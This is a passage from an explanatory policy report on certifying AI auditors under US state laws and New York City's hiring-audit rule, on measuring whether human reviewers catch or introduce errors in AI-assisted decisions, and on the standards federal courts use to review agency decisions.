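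The register law, as enacted (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), applies to audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. An auditor pays a yearly fee and provides contact details, a description of its services, its standard operating procedure and any certifications it holds. There is no exam, and an auditor with no certifications can still register. The agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

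The competence requirement applies later, when the auditor has a client. The people on an audit must "collectively" have the necessary knowledge and skills, including any specialist expertise. A doctor and a statistician could therefore qualify as a team even if neither would alone. The audit firm itself decides whether its team meets the requirement. The agency may investigate complaints, remove a firm from the register and adopt further professional standards.

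AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's standards, which include a duty to be competent. The agency's power to add standards is in the same paragraph as those rules, so on a plain reading accountants would not have to meet any AI-specific requirement it adds. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy.

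The independence rules forbid auditors to check their own work or to have interests that would impair their judgment. Nobody may audit a matter for which they had material responsibility as the client's employee in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit, so an auditor could begin negotiating for one soon after signing a favourable report.

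At a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal, which reports on public meetings. The witness warned that a register without such standards would "breed distrust". The objection still has some force, because auditors must now follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". But the register will include what each auditor claims about its methods, and the agency can remove auditors that break the rules.

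SB 813 comes closer to testing competence. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must submit their qualifications and proposed methods. The agency must consider whether each applicant has staff with enough technical expertise and is free from control by the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The criteria will determine how much expertise is enough, and the working groups that advise on them must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

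Companies do not have to hire one of these organisations, but they may want to. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. Mondaq reports that an executive order of 18 September, issued after the signing, moved some deadlines in both laws forward by about a year.

Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but has no register of auditors. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the law's rules on managing and disclosing catastrophic risks. California and New York only require such developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins'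 *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

The Illinois auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of such models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the results. The audit provisions don't name a body to approve auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor is competent. The developer's choice is at least partly visible to the public, because the audit report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest and their methods, and the developer must publish a redacted copy.

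Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the penalties, which go up to $3 million per violation. The attorney general could presumably challenge a plainly unqualified auditor. The same report lists Anthropic among those whose concerns led to amendments on auditor qualifications, so a company the law will probably cover helped shape the rules on who may audit it.

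The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is stricter. Firms that audit the largest platforms under the Act may not sell them related non-audit services for 12 months before or after the audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Act's audits with those in Illinois.

Neither the Illinois audit nor the Digital Services Act would help the woman in the disability case. The Illinois law addresses risks such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, not an agency's wrong decisions about benefits.

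### The White House accord

The voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 sets a much looser requirement. Each company is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its safety controls do what they should. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord designates no agency to supervise this and creates no government certification. Desai, who would gain from stricter rules, correctly complains that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

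*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), another auditor's commentary, argues that a credible audit market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. If a careful report and a careless one fulfil the same promise, a company has little reason to pay more for the careful one.

The companies have since added deadlines. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a White House statement issued after a meeting on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The quoted passages contain nothing about the auditor's qualifications.

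Even a well-qualified auditor needs people inside the company to talk freely. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, colleagues who fear the same treatment will probably tell evaluators less.

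### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City has already tried compulsory audits by private firms. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The main calculation is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is $0.30/0.40 = 0.75$. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

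The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" who didn't help to develop or use the tool and has no financial interest in the employer or vendor. They require no licence, exam or accreditation.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An outsider can't tell whether an employer has no such tool or is ignoring the law.

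*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners involved with the audits. It concluded that the law did not define the tools or the independent auditor clearly enough, so auditors and vendors had to settle its meaning in practice.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls never reached the right department. Job applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know about, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance.

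### When the audited company pays

In nearly all these schemes, the organisation being audited chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports serious faults may lose that client, and a reputation for finding faults may deter new ones. Bans on payment by result, as in Illinois and SB 813, don't remove this incentive to be lenient, because the client can hire someone else next year.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because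 the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the effect was due to payment and how much to the repeat measurements. Smokestack readings are also much easier to repeat than an assessment of a complex model.

Companies still pay their own financial auditors, but a regulator now oversees those auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors of public companies from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. Public companies pay most of the levy that funds the board. States still license individual accountants.

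In 39% of the audits the board inspected in 2024, the auditor still had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. The board picks many of the riskier audits to inspect, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A comparable board for AI would also have less to check audits against. Financial inspectors can compare an audit with detailed accounting rules, while Krywko (2026) observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

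Public auditors don't take a fee from the client. In his proposal for judicial deference, the legal researcher Nicholas Caputo lists government bodies that could audit agencies' AI. A federal inspector general, for example, is publicly funded to examine an agency. The law requires inspectors general to have integrity and demonstrated ability in a field such as auditing or law, but not knowledge of AI. It also lets the president dismiss them, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 at once. A federal judge later held that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice and reasons, but she didn't reinstate the inspectors general.

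Every overseer also needs someone to vouch for it. A company hires a certification body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredits that body, and accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate UKAS. In American financial auditing, the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the oversight board, and the president nominates the commissioners, whom the Senate confirms. The president and senators get their authority from being elected, and few of them could audit a company, let alone an AI model.

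An agency that checks an auditor's results depends less on the chain of certifiers behind the auditor. Suppose an auditor reports that 5% of the disability model's recommendations to end a benefit are wrong. The agency could draw 200 of those recommendations at random and pay doctors with no stake in the answer to decide each case without seeing what the model recommended. If the auditor is right, the doctors should find about 10 errors. If they find 30, the auditor's figure is almost certainly too low, whatever certificates the auditor holds. The agency would still have to trust the medical board that licensed the doctors, but it would no longer have to take the auditor's competence on trust.

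## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

An agency can check its caseworkers in much the same way as its auditor, by counting how many of the model's mistakes they correct and how many of its good recommendations they reject. The laws that require human review set no threshold for either number.

Psychologists describe two ways reviewers fail. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, which leads reviewers to miss its errors. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to disregard a machine's advice, often after seeing it make a mistake, even when the machine is more accurate. Reviewers with this tendency can introduce new errors by overriding correct recommendations.

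### When review adds more errors than it removes

Let $e$ be the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong. Let $d$ be the detection rate, the share of those wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. Let $f$ be the rate of wrongful overrides, the share of correct recommendations that she overturns. After review, the remaining errors are the ones she missed plus the ones she introduced:

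$$\text{error after review} = e(1-d) + (1-e)f$$

The formula assumes that overturning a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. This is true if there are only two options, such as ending a benefit or continuing it.

Suppose the disability model discussed earlier makes 10,000 recommendations to end a benefit, and 5%, or 500, are wrong. If caseworkers detect 40% of the wrong ones, they correct 200 and miss 300. If they also overturn 3% of the 9,500 correct recommendations, they add 285 new errors. The total is then 585 errors, or 5.85%, so review makes the decisions less accurate even though the caseworkers left 97% of the correct recommendations alone.

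Review leaves the number of errors unchanged when it corrects as many decisions as it spoils, which means $ed = (1-e)f$, where $e$ is the AI's error rate, $d$ is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers overturn, and $f$ is the share of correct ones they overturn. With a 5% error rate, review reduces errors only if the caseworkers are more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a correct one. If they keep overturning 3% of the correct ones, they must overturn more than 57% of the wrong ones. If they keep overturning 40% of the wrong ones, they must overturn less than about 2.1% of the correct ones.

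The task gets harder as the model improves, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more chances to overturn a correct recommendation. If the model were wrong 20% of the time, the same caseworkers would reduce the error rate to 14.4%. If it were wrong 1% of the time, they would raise the rate to about 3.6%. They help only when the model's error rate is above $f/(d+f)$, or about 7%. Reviewers who improved an agency's decisions could therefore start making them worse after the agency buys a better model. The 5% is an average over all recommendations, and the rate among the decisions that people contest may be quite different.

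But the formula gives all errors equal weight. If a caseworker misses the model's error, a disabled person loses her income, and if the caseworker wrongly overrides the model, the agency keeps paying someone who no longer qualifies. The caseworker's office prevents 200 errors of the first kind but makes 285 of the second. Its overrides do more good than harm if wrongly ending a benefit is more than about 1.4 times as bad as wrongly continuing one, and most people would probably say it is much worse than that. In other jobs, both kinds of error hurt someone. A child-protection worker who wrongly overrides a score may leave a child in danger or send an investigator to a blameless family.

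### Experiments with people and AI

The largest body of recent evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. Their meta-analysis pools 1,955 experimental comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, such as language models. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. In the 171 comparisons where the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

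The first result supports giving caseworkers an AI system, but it doesn't show that caseworkers using it improve on the system's own decisions. An agency deciding whether human review adds accuracy needs the second comparison, which is less encouraging and is based on far less data.

Neither average measures how well officials review decisions. The experiments measured speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and their results varied widely. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

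*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier review by the same team, covers tasks closer to a caseworker's job. It includes 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which did not use generative AI. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, and a human made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. As in the later review, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

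For an employer, the most useful finding is that the effect of combining people with AI depended on which performed better alone. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

One experiment in the review shows the difference clearly because it used the same design and the same level of AI accuracy for several tasks. In one task, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer were right 69% of the time. In another, people identified birds. They were right 81% of the time alone, the AI was again right 73% of the time, and together they were right 90% of the time.

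The formula gives a rough idea of how people changed the AI's answers, which were wrong 27% of the time in both tasks. In the bird task, the final error rate was 10%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, even if they never overturned a correct answer. In the hotel review task, the final error rate was 31%, so they must have overturned at least 5% of the AI's correct answers, even if they corrected none of its mistakes.

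Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the machine. If so, lower-paid and less experienced caseworkers will be poor at this judgment, which the agency still needs from them. The explanation is a hypothesis that the experiments didn't test directly.

### Call screeners, judges and recruiters

Participants in laboratory studies have little at stake, whereas staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate a family. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. The software marked the highest-risk calls as "mandatory" investigations, but staff could decline one with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that some scores were wrong because a fault had fed the model incorrect data, often a zero in place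 of a real entry.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 referrals. Staff investigated 66% of all referrals marked mandatory but only 57% of those the software had marked by mistake, so they rejected 43% of the mistaken flags.

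Staff were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among referrals with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often sound, since social workers offered services after the investigation to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

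The 43% shouldn't go into the formula as $d$, because "wrong" in this study means that the displayed score differed from the recalculated one, not that the family did or didn't need a visit. Staff also rejected about a third of all mandatory flags, many of them correct. Using that share as $f$ would make their work look disastrous, but a caller may give a good reason to leave a high-scoring family alone, and the county never expected staff to follow every score. The study is good evidence that experienced staff can tell some faulty scores from sound ones, but it doesn't measure the error rate of their decisions.

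De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped. Staff could still look up the original records, which often contained the data missing from the model, and they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Staff hired after 2016 might not do as well, and the disability caseworker would not either unless she had time to open the file.

Since July 2002, Virginia courts have used a risk score when sentencing people for drug offences, theft or fraud. For the quarter of eligible defendants with the lowest scores, the sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative such as probation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just on either side of the cutoff. Those who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.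 The score clearly influenced judges, yet they followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative sentence. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Much of the disagreement was about age. Young people reoffend more often, so the software gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Simulations suggested that if judges had fully followed the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, compared with the actual rise of 4 points. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports that strictly following the scores would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

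Whether the judges' leniency towards young defendants was a mistake depends on the purpose of sentencing, which the model can't determine. In the courts that responded most to the score, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores, which is harder to defend.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment that the European Commission's research centre ran on discrimination. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI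 that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they still picked up some of the discriminatory AI's bias. Without AI, they slightly favoured women, and with the discriminatory AI they favoured men.

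The payments complicate this result because they gave participants a financial reason to accept the biased advice. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. Real recruiters may be under similar pressure. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

Gaudeul and colleagues also cite Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's (2023) research on public-sector decisions, which uses the term "selective adherence" for accepting an algorithm's advice when it matches one's existing beliefs. A caseworker who suspects that people with back pain exaggerate would then approve wrong recommendations against them and overturn correct ones in their favour. Her overall detection rate could be fairly high even if she caught almost none of the errors that harm people with back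 pain. The Commission's own experiment only partly supports this concern, because participants' preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

### Green's argument that review legitimises bad systems

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world and claimed that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. He cites police in London, who judged three times as many matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct as actually were, and American judges who often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial.

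His second claim is that requiring human review lets an agency adopt an algorithm that it could not have defended on its merits. Legislators may worry that the algorithm makes mistakes or ignores individual circumstances, but they worry less once a human must approve each decision. If the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the decision, although she chose neither the software nor her workload.

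*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) describes an employee who ranks job applicants with software that is unsuitable for some of them. Nobody has trained her to recognise those cases, her managers encourage her to use the software for everyone, and she has no time to do otherwise. She can truthfully explain why she relied on it, but her explanation doesn't justify the ranking. Disciplining her would not change the managers' decisions.

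Green would require an agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm for important decisions, and to produce evidence that the planned human review works, before using the algorithm. The public would then have to review and approve that justification. If officials expect to override a system often, he argues, they should improve it or stop using it.

Green's first claim is too sweeping. He acknowledges the Allegheny study as an exception, and the experiment with birds shows that people can greatly improve on an AI that performs worse than they do. But this is an awkward defence of human review, because it is strongest for AIs that perform worse than their reviewers, and an agency probably shouldn't buy those.

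The second claim doesn't require the first to be entirely true. Even if reviewers catch 40% of errors, a legislature that assumes they catch nearly all of them will accept a worse model than it should. A survey of policy documents can't show how often this has happened. That would require finding agencies that would have rejected a system if they hadn't been able to promise human review.

### Explanations, training and written reasons

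One reply to Green is that reviewers need better tools. Many designers add an explanation of the AI's answer or a statement of how confident it is. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither made a significant difference, and Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. In the 2026 analysis, however, people gained more from working with the AI when it gave an explanation. That gain is measured against people working alone, so it doesn't show that explanations help anyone catch the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that their analysis can't separate the effect of explanations from that of other features of the same experiments.

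Dividing the work looks more promising, since combinations of people and AI in the 2026 analysis did better when each handled different parts of a task. At the benefits agency, the model could check dates and payment records. The caseworker could read the medical reports and form her own view before seeing any recommendation, though this would take longer than two minutes.

Training has a mixed record too. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. But *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds people at the United States Military Academy less prone to automation bias than the general public. Training may be the reason, but the academy also selects its students, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. The study also concludes that reducing automation bias doesn't by itself reduce algorithm aversion,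 so a course that raises $d$ may leave $f$ unchanged. A course that merely teaches caseworkers to be suspicious could raise both, and with a model that is right 95% of the time, the rise in $f$ would do more harm than the rise in $d$ would do good.

Legislators could also require written reasons. Virginia's judges must justify any sentence outside the guidelines, and about 80% of their sentences comply. They don't have to explain ignoring a recommendation for an alternative sentence, and they ignored more than half of those recommendations. This suggests that requiring written reasons discourages departures, though the guidelines are also easier to follow because they allow a range of sentences. If reviewers must give reasons only when they disagree with a model, they will probably make fewer wrongful overrides but also let more of its errors stand. Requiring a short reason for approvals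 as well would remove that imbalance, unless caseworkers paste the same reason into every file.

Participants in the Commission's experiment asked for guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether they had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the project, recommends giving decision-makers guidelines on overriding and data on their own performance and possible biases. It also recommends continuously monitoring outcomes.

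Agencies may be tempted to monitor only how often people override the system, because monitoring outcomes is harder. The caseworkers in the example overturn 200 wrong recommendations and 285 correct ones, or 4.85% of the total. Although 59% of these overrides are mistakes, a manager might think the override rate almost ideal because the model is wrong 5% of the time. Another office that catches 90% of the errors and wrongly overturns only 0.3% of the correct recommendations would have nearly the same override rate, about 4.8%, but its error rate after review would be about 0.8%, compared with 5.85% for the first office.

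### What a certifying body could measure

A certifying body that tested reviewers by performance would have to measure $d$ and $f$ separately, using a different method for each.

An examiner, such as an inspector under the AI Act, could test detection by planting wrong recommendations in the caseworkers' ordinary queue, with a safeguard so that nobody loses a benefit because of a test. Airport security does something similar when it inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Rechecking approved files would be slow, because in the example only about 3 in every 100 approvals are wrong. The caseworkers shouldn't know which files are tests, because they would probably look much harder than usual in an announced exam where half the recommendations are wrong.

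An examiner can measure wrongful overrides with less work by rechecking real decisions than by planting files. Independent doctors could recheck 100 of the office's 485 overrides blind. If they found that 59 were mistakes, the examiner could estimate about 285 wrongful overrides in all, or 3% of the correct recommendations. Estimating a 3% rate to within one percentage point with planted files would take about 1,100 files with correct recommendations.

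The planted errors should also be of several kinds. A caseworker might catch 80% of the recommendations that rest on an outdated medical report and none of those in which the model wrongly counted a gap in treatment as recovery. If the test contained equal numbers of each, her overall score of 40% would not show that she missed every error of the second kind. The examiner should report the results by type of error and, to detect selective adherence, by the group of people affected.

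Small tests give imprecise results. A caseworker who catches 20 of 50 planted errors scores 40%, but her true rate could plausibly be from about 27% to 54%. An examiner could pass or fail a whole office with more confidence than an individual, and judging the office would also make sense because it sets the caseload.

All of this assumes that someone knows the right answer. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, who had no AI tool to review. The same magistrate decided similar cases alike 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time, close to chance. If experts on benefits disagree that much, a test based on one expert's answers would mostly measure whether the caseworker agrees with that expert. The examiner could use only files on which several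 experts independently agree, but this would leave out the hard cases. The examiner could also give a caseworker the same file twice, some weeks apart, to measure her consistency.

The researchers who studied the magistrates looked for decisions that no simple formula could predict from the court's data. These made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. The researchers examined a sample by hand, and every case involved a data error, charges in another county, or a detail missing from the data. An override that looks irrational in the data may have a good reason in the case file, so examiners who grade the caseworkers need the whole file too.

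Finally, the examiner should test the model alone and the caseworkers alone on the same files, because a good combined score doesn't show that both are contributing. The results would apply only to that model and that kind of case. If the vendor updates the software, the measured detection rate may no longer be valid, and the office would need to repeat the test, even though a medical licence would remain valid after such an update.

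## The standards courts use to review government agencies

An examiner can test the disability caseworkers to measure how often they are right. But a court hearing the woman's challenge to the loss of her benefit reviews only that decision.

In American federal courts, the standard of review depends mainly on the kind of question the agency answered. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 contains the general rules, and Congress can set a different standard for a particular programme.

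### Questions that judges decide afresh

Federal courts now decide what a statute means under *de novo* review, the least deferential standard. In the leading case, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the APA requires judges to use their own judgment on questions of law. Congress sometimes orders *de novo* review of other questions. Under the Freedom of Information Act, for example, a court decides afresh whether an agency may withhold a document (Barczewski, *Chevron Deference*, 2023).

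A judge who decides afresh can still give weight to the agency's view. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), seven employees of a meat-packing plant in Texas wanted overtime pay for nights they spent on call for fire alarms. The official who administered the wage law had published his views on when waiting counts as work. The Supreme Court held that his views deserved weight but didn't bind judges, who could reject them if unpersuaded. The weight depended on how thoroughly he had considered the question, how sound his reasoning was and whether he had been consistent over time. An agency that has read a benefits statute the same way for thirty years, and explained why, will therefore get more weight than one that changed its reading last month to suit new software.

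### *Chevron* and what replaced it

From 1984 to 2024, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* let an agency win on a question of law even if the judge was unpersuaded. The case concerned the Clean Air Act, which made certain states require permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could add a polluting unit without such a permit if the plant's total emissions didn't rise. An environmental group argued that each large unit was a separate source.

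The Supreme Court resolved the dispute with a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had directly answered the question, and if it had, that answer was final. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if another seemed better. The justices found the Clean Air Act ambiguous and the agency's reading reasonable.

Barczewski identifies three reasons in the opinion. By leaving a gap in the statute, Congress had implicitly given the agency the power to fill it. The agency also knew this technical field better than judges did. Finally, choosing between competing interests is a political decision that belongs to officials who answer to an elected president.

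Herring-fishing companies brought *Loper Bright* because they objected to paying up to $710 a day for observers on their boats. In its decision, the Supreme Court rejected all three reasons for deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that many ambiguities are probably unintentional, so they don't show that Congress wanted an agency rather than a court to resolve them. He wrote that agencies have "no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities", while courts resolve them all the time, and that judges in technical cases can read the agency's explanation and the parties' arguments. He also wrote that judges are not making policy when they work out what a law means.

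The answer on expertise is convincing in the fishing case, since knowing about herring doesn't help anyone decide whether a statute lets the government charge for observers. It is less convincing when the disputed word is scientific. In her dissent, Justice Kagan gave the example of deciding when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the law on biological drugs. A judge can ask the agency for help, but may then have to choose between chemists who disagree.

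*Loper Bright* ended judges' duty to accept an agency's reading of a statute when they think it is wrong. Earlier rulings that upheld specific agency actions under *Chevron* remain valid, including *Chevron*'s own ruling on air pollution. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to regulate where "appropriate". The court then checks that the agency stayed within its powers and reasoned properly. The Supreme Court also noted that the APA requires deferential review of an agency's policy choices and factual findings.

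*Chevron* never applied to those findings, because it was a rule about the meaning of statutes. The agency could have used it to defend a definition of "disability", but not a finding that this woman can stand for six hours a day or a forecast that her back will improve. Most AI outputs resemble the finding or the forecast, and courts defer to those under other standards. An agency that relies on AI outputs therefore lost little deference when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*.

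### Reasons and evidence

*Arbitrary-and-capricious review* applies to an agency's policies and other uses of discretion. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 the federal road-safety agency had withdrawn a rule that required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. Most carmakers planned to install belts that owners could easily detach, and the agency doubted that these would save many lives. The agency never considered requiring airbags, which didn't have that weakness. The Supreme Court sent the matter back for the agency to reconsider.

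Under *State Farm*, a court rejects a decision if the agency relied on factors that Congress didn't want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. It also rejects a decision too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of opinion. The court may not reject a decision just for being unwise. A welfare agency could fail the *State Farm* test if it adopted the disability model without considering that a gap in treatment doesn't always mean recovery.

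*Substantial-evidence review* applies to the facts an agency finds in a formal hearing. The Social Security Act also requires it for disability benefits, so it would govern much of the woman's case if her benefits came from the Social Security Administration. The standard demands less evidence than the word "substantial" suggests. The agency needs more than a trace, but only as much as a reasonable person could accept as enough. If one doctor thinks the woman can work and another thinks she can't, a court could uphold either conclusion, provided the agency gave sound reasons for preferring that doctor's opinion.

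*Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) shows how little this standard can require. Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, applied for disability benefits. At his hearing, a vocational expert testified that someone with his limitations could work as a bench assembler or a sorter, and that the economy had 240,000 bench assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs. She said her figures came partly from her own private surveys. Biestek's lawyer asked to see the surveys, but the expert wanted to keep her clients' files confidential, and the hearing judge didn't make her hand them over.

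The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that an expert's refusal to share her data doesn't automatically disqualify her testimony. A court should consider the refusal along with everything else, and it will sometimes be a good reason to doubt her. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought that an expert's bare conclusion couldn't be substantial evidence when she had refused a request for its basis. His objection is strong, since cross-examination is of limited use when only the witness knows where a number came from. But Biestek's lawyer could at least question her about her methods.

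The order of these two standards is debatable, because a court would often reach the same result on a factual question under either. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), an unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that which one applies depends on whether the agency used formal or informal proceedings, and calls both "rather deferential".

### Technical predictions

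In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court held that courts must generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions in its special field "at the frontiers of science". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste would not leak from permanent storage. No such storage existed, so nobody could test the assumption, but the Court upheld it. The Court also considered that the Commission had disclosed the uncertainty and had used cautious estimates elsewhere that could compensate for this optimistic one.

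The justices extended this kind of deference in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah. Environmental law required a "detailed" report on the railway's effects, and the board published one of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court threw out the approval because the report didn't fully analyse the extra drilling and refining that the railway would cause.

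The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that the meaning of "detailed" was a legal question, but that whether this report had enough detail was mostly for the board to decide. Courts should not interfere with such choices if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness", a phrase the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) emphasises in its summary. The justices separately held that the statute didn't require the board to study drilling and refining.

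Columbia Law School (2025) argues that the new case goes beyond *Baltimore Gas*, which supported extra deference for particular kinds of judgment, such as scientific predictions. The new case extends that deference to nearly every choice an agency makes in an environmental report.

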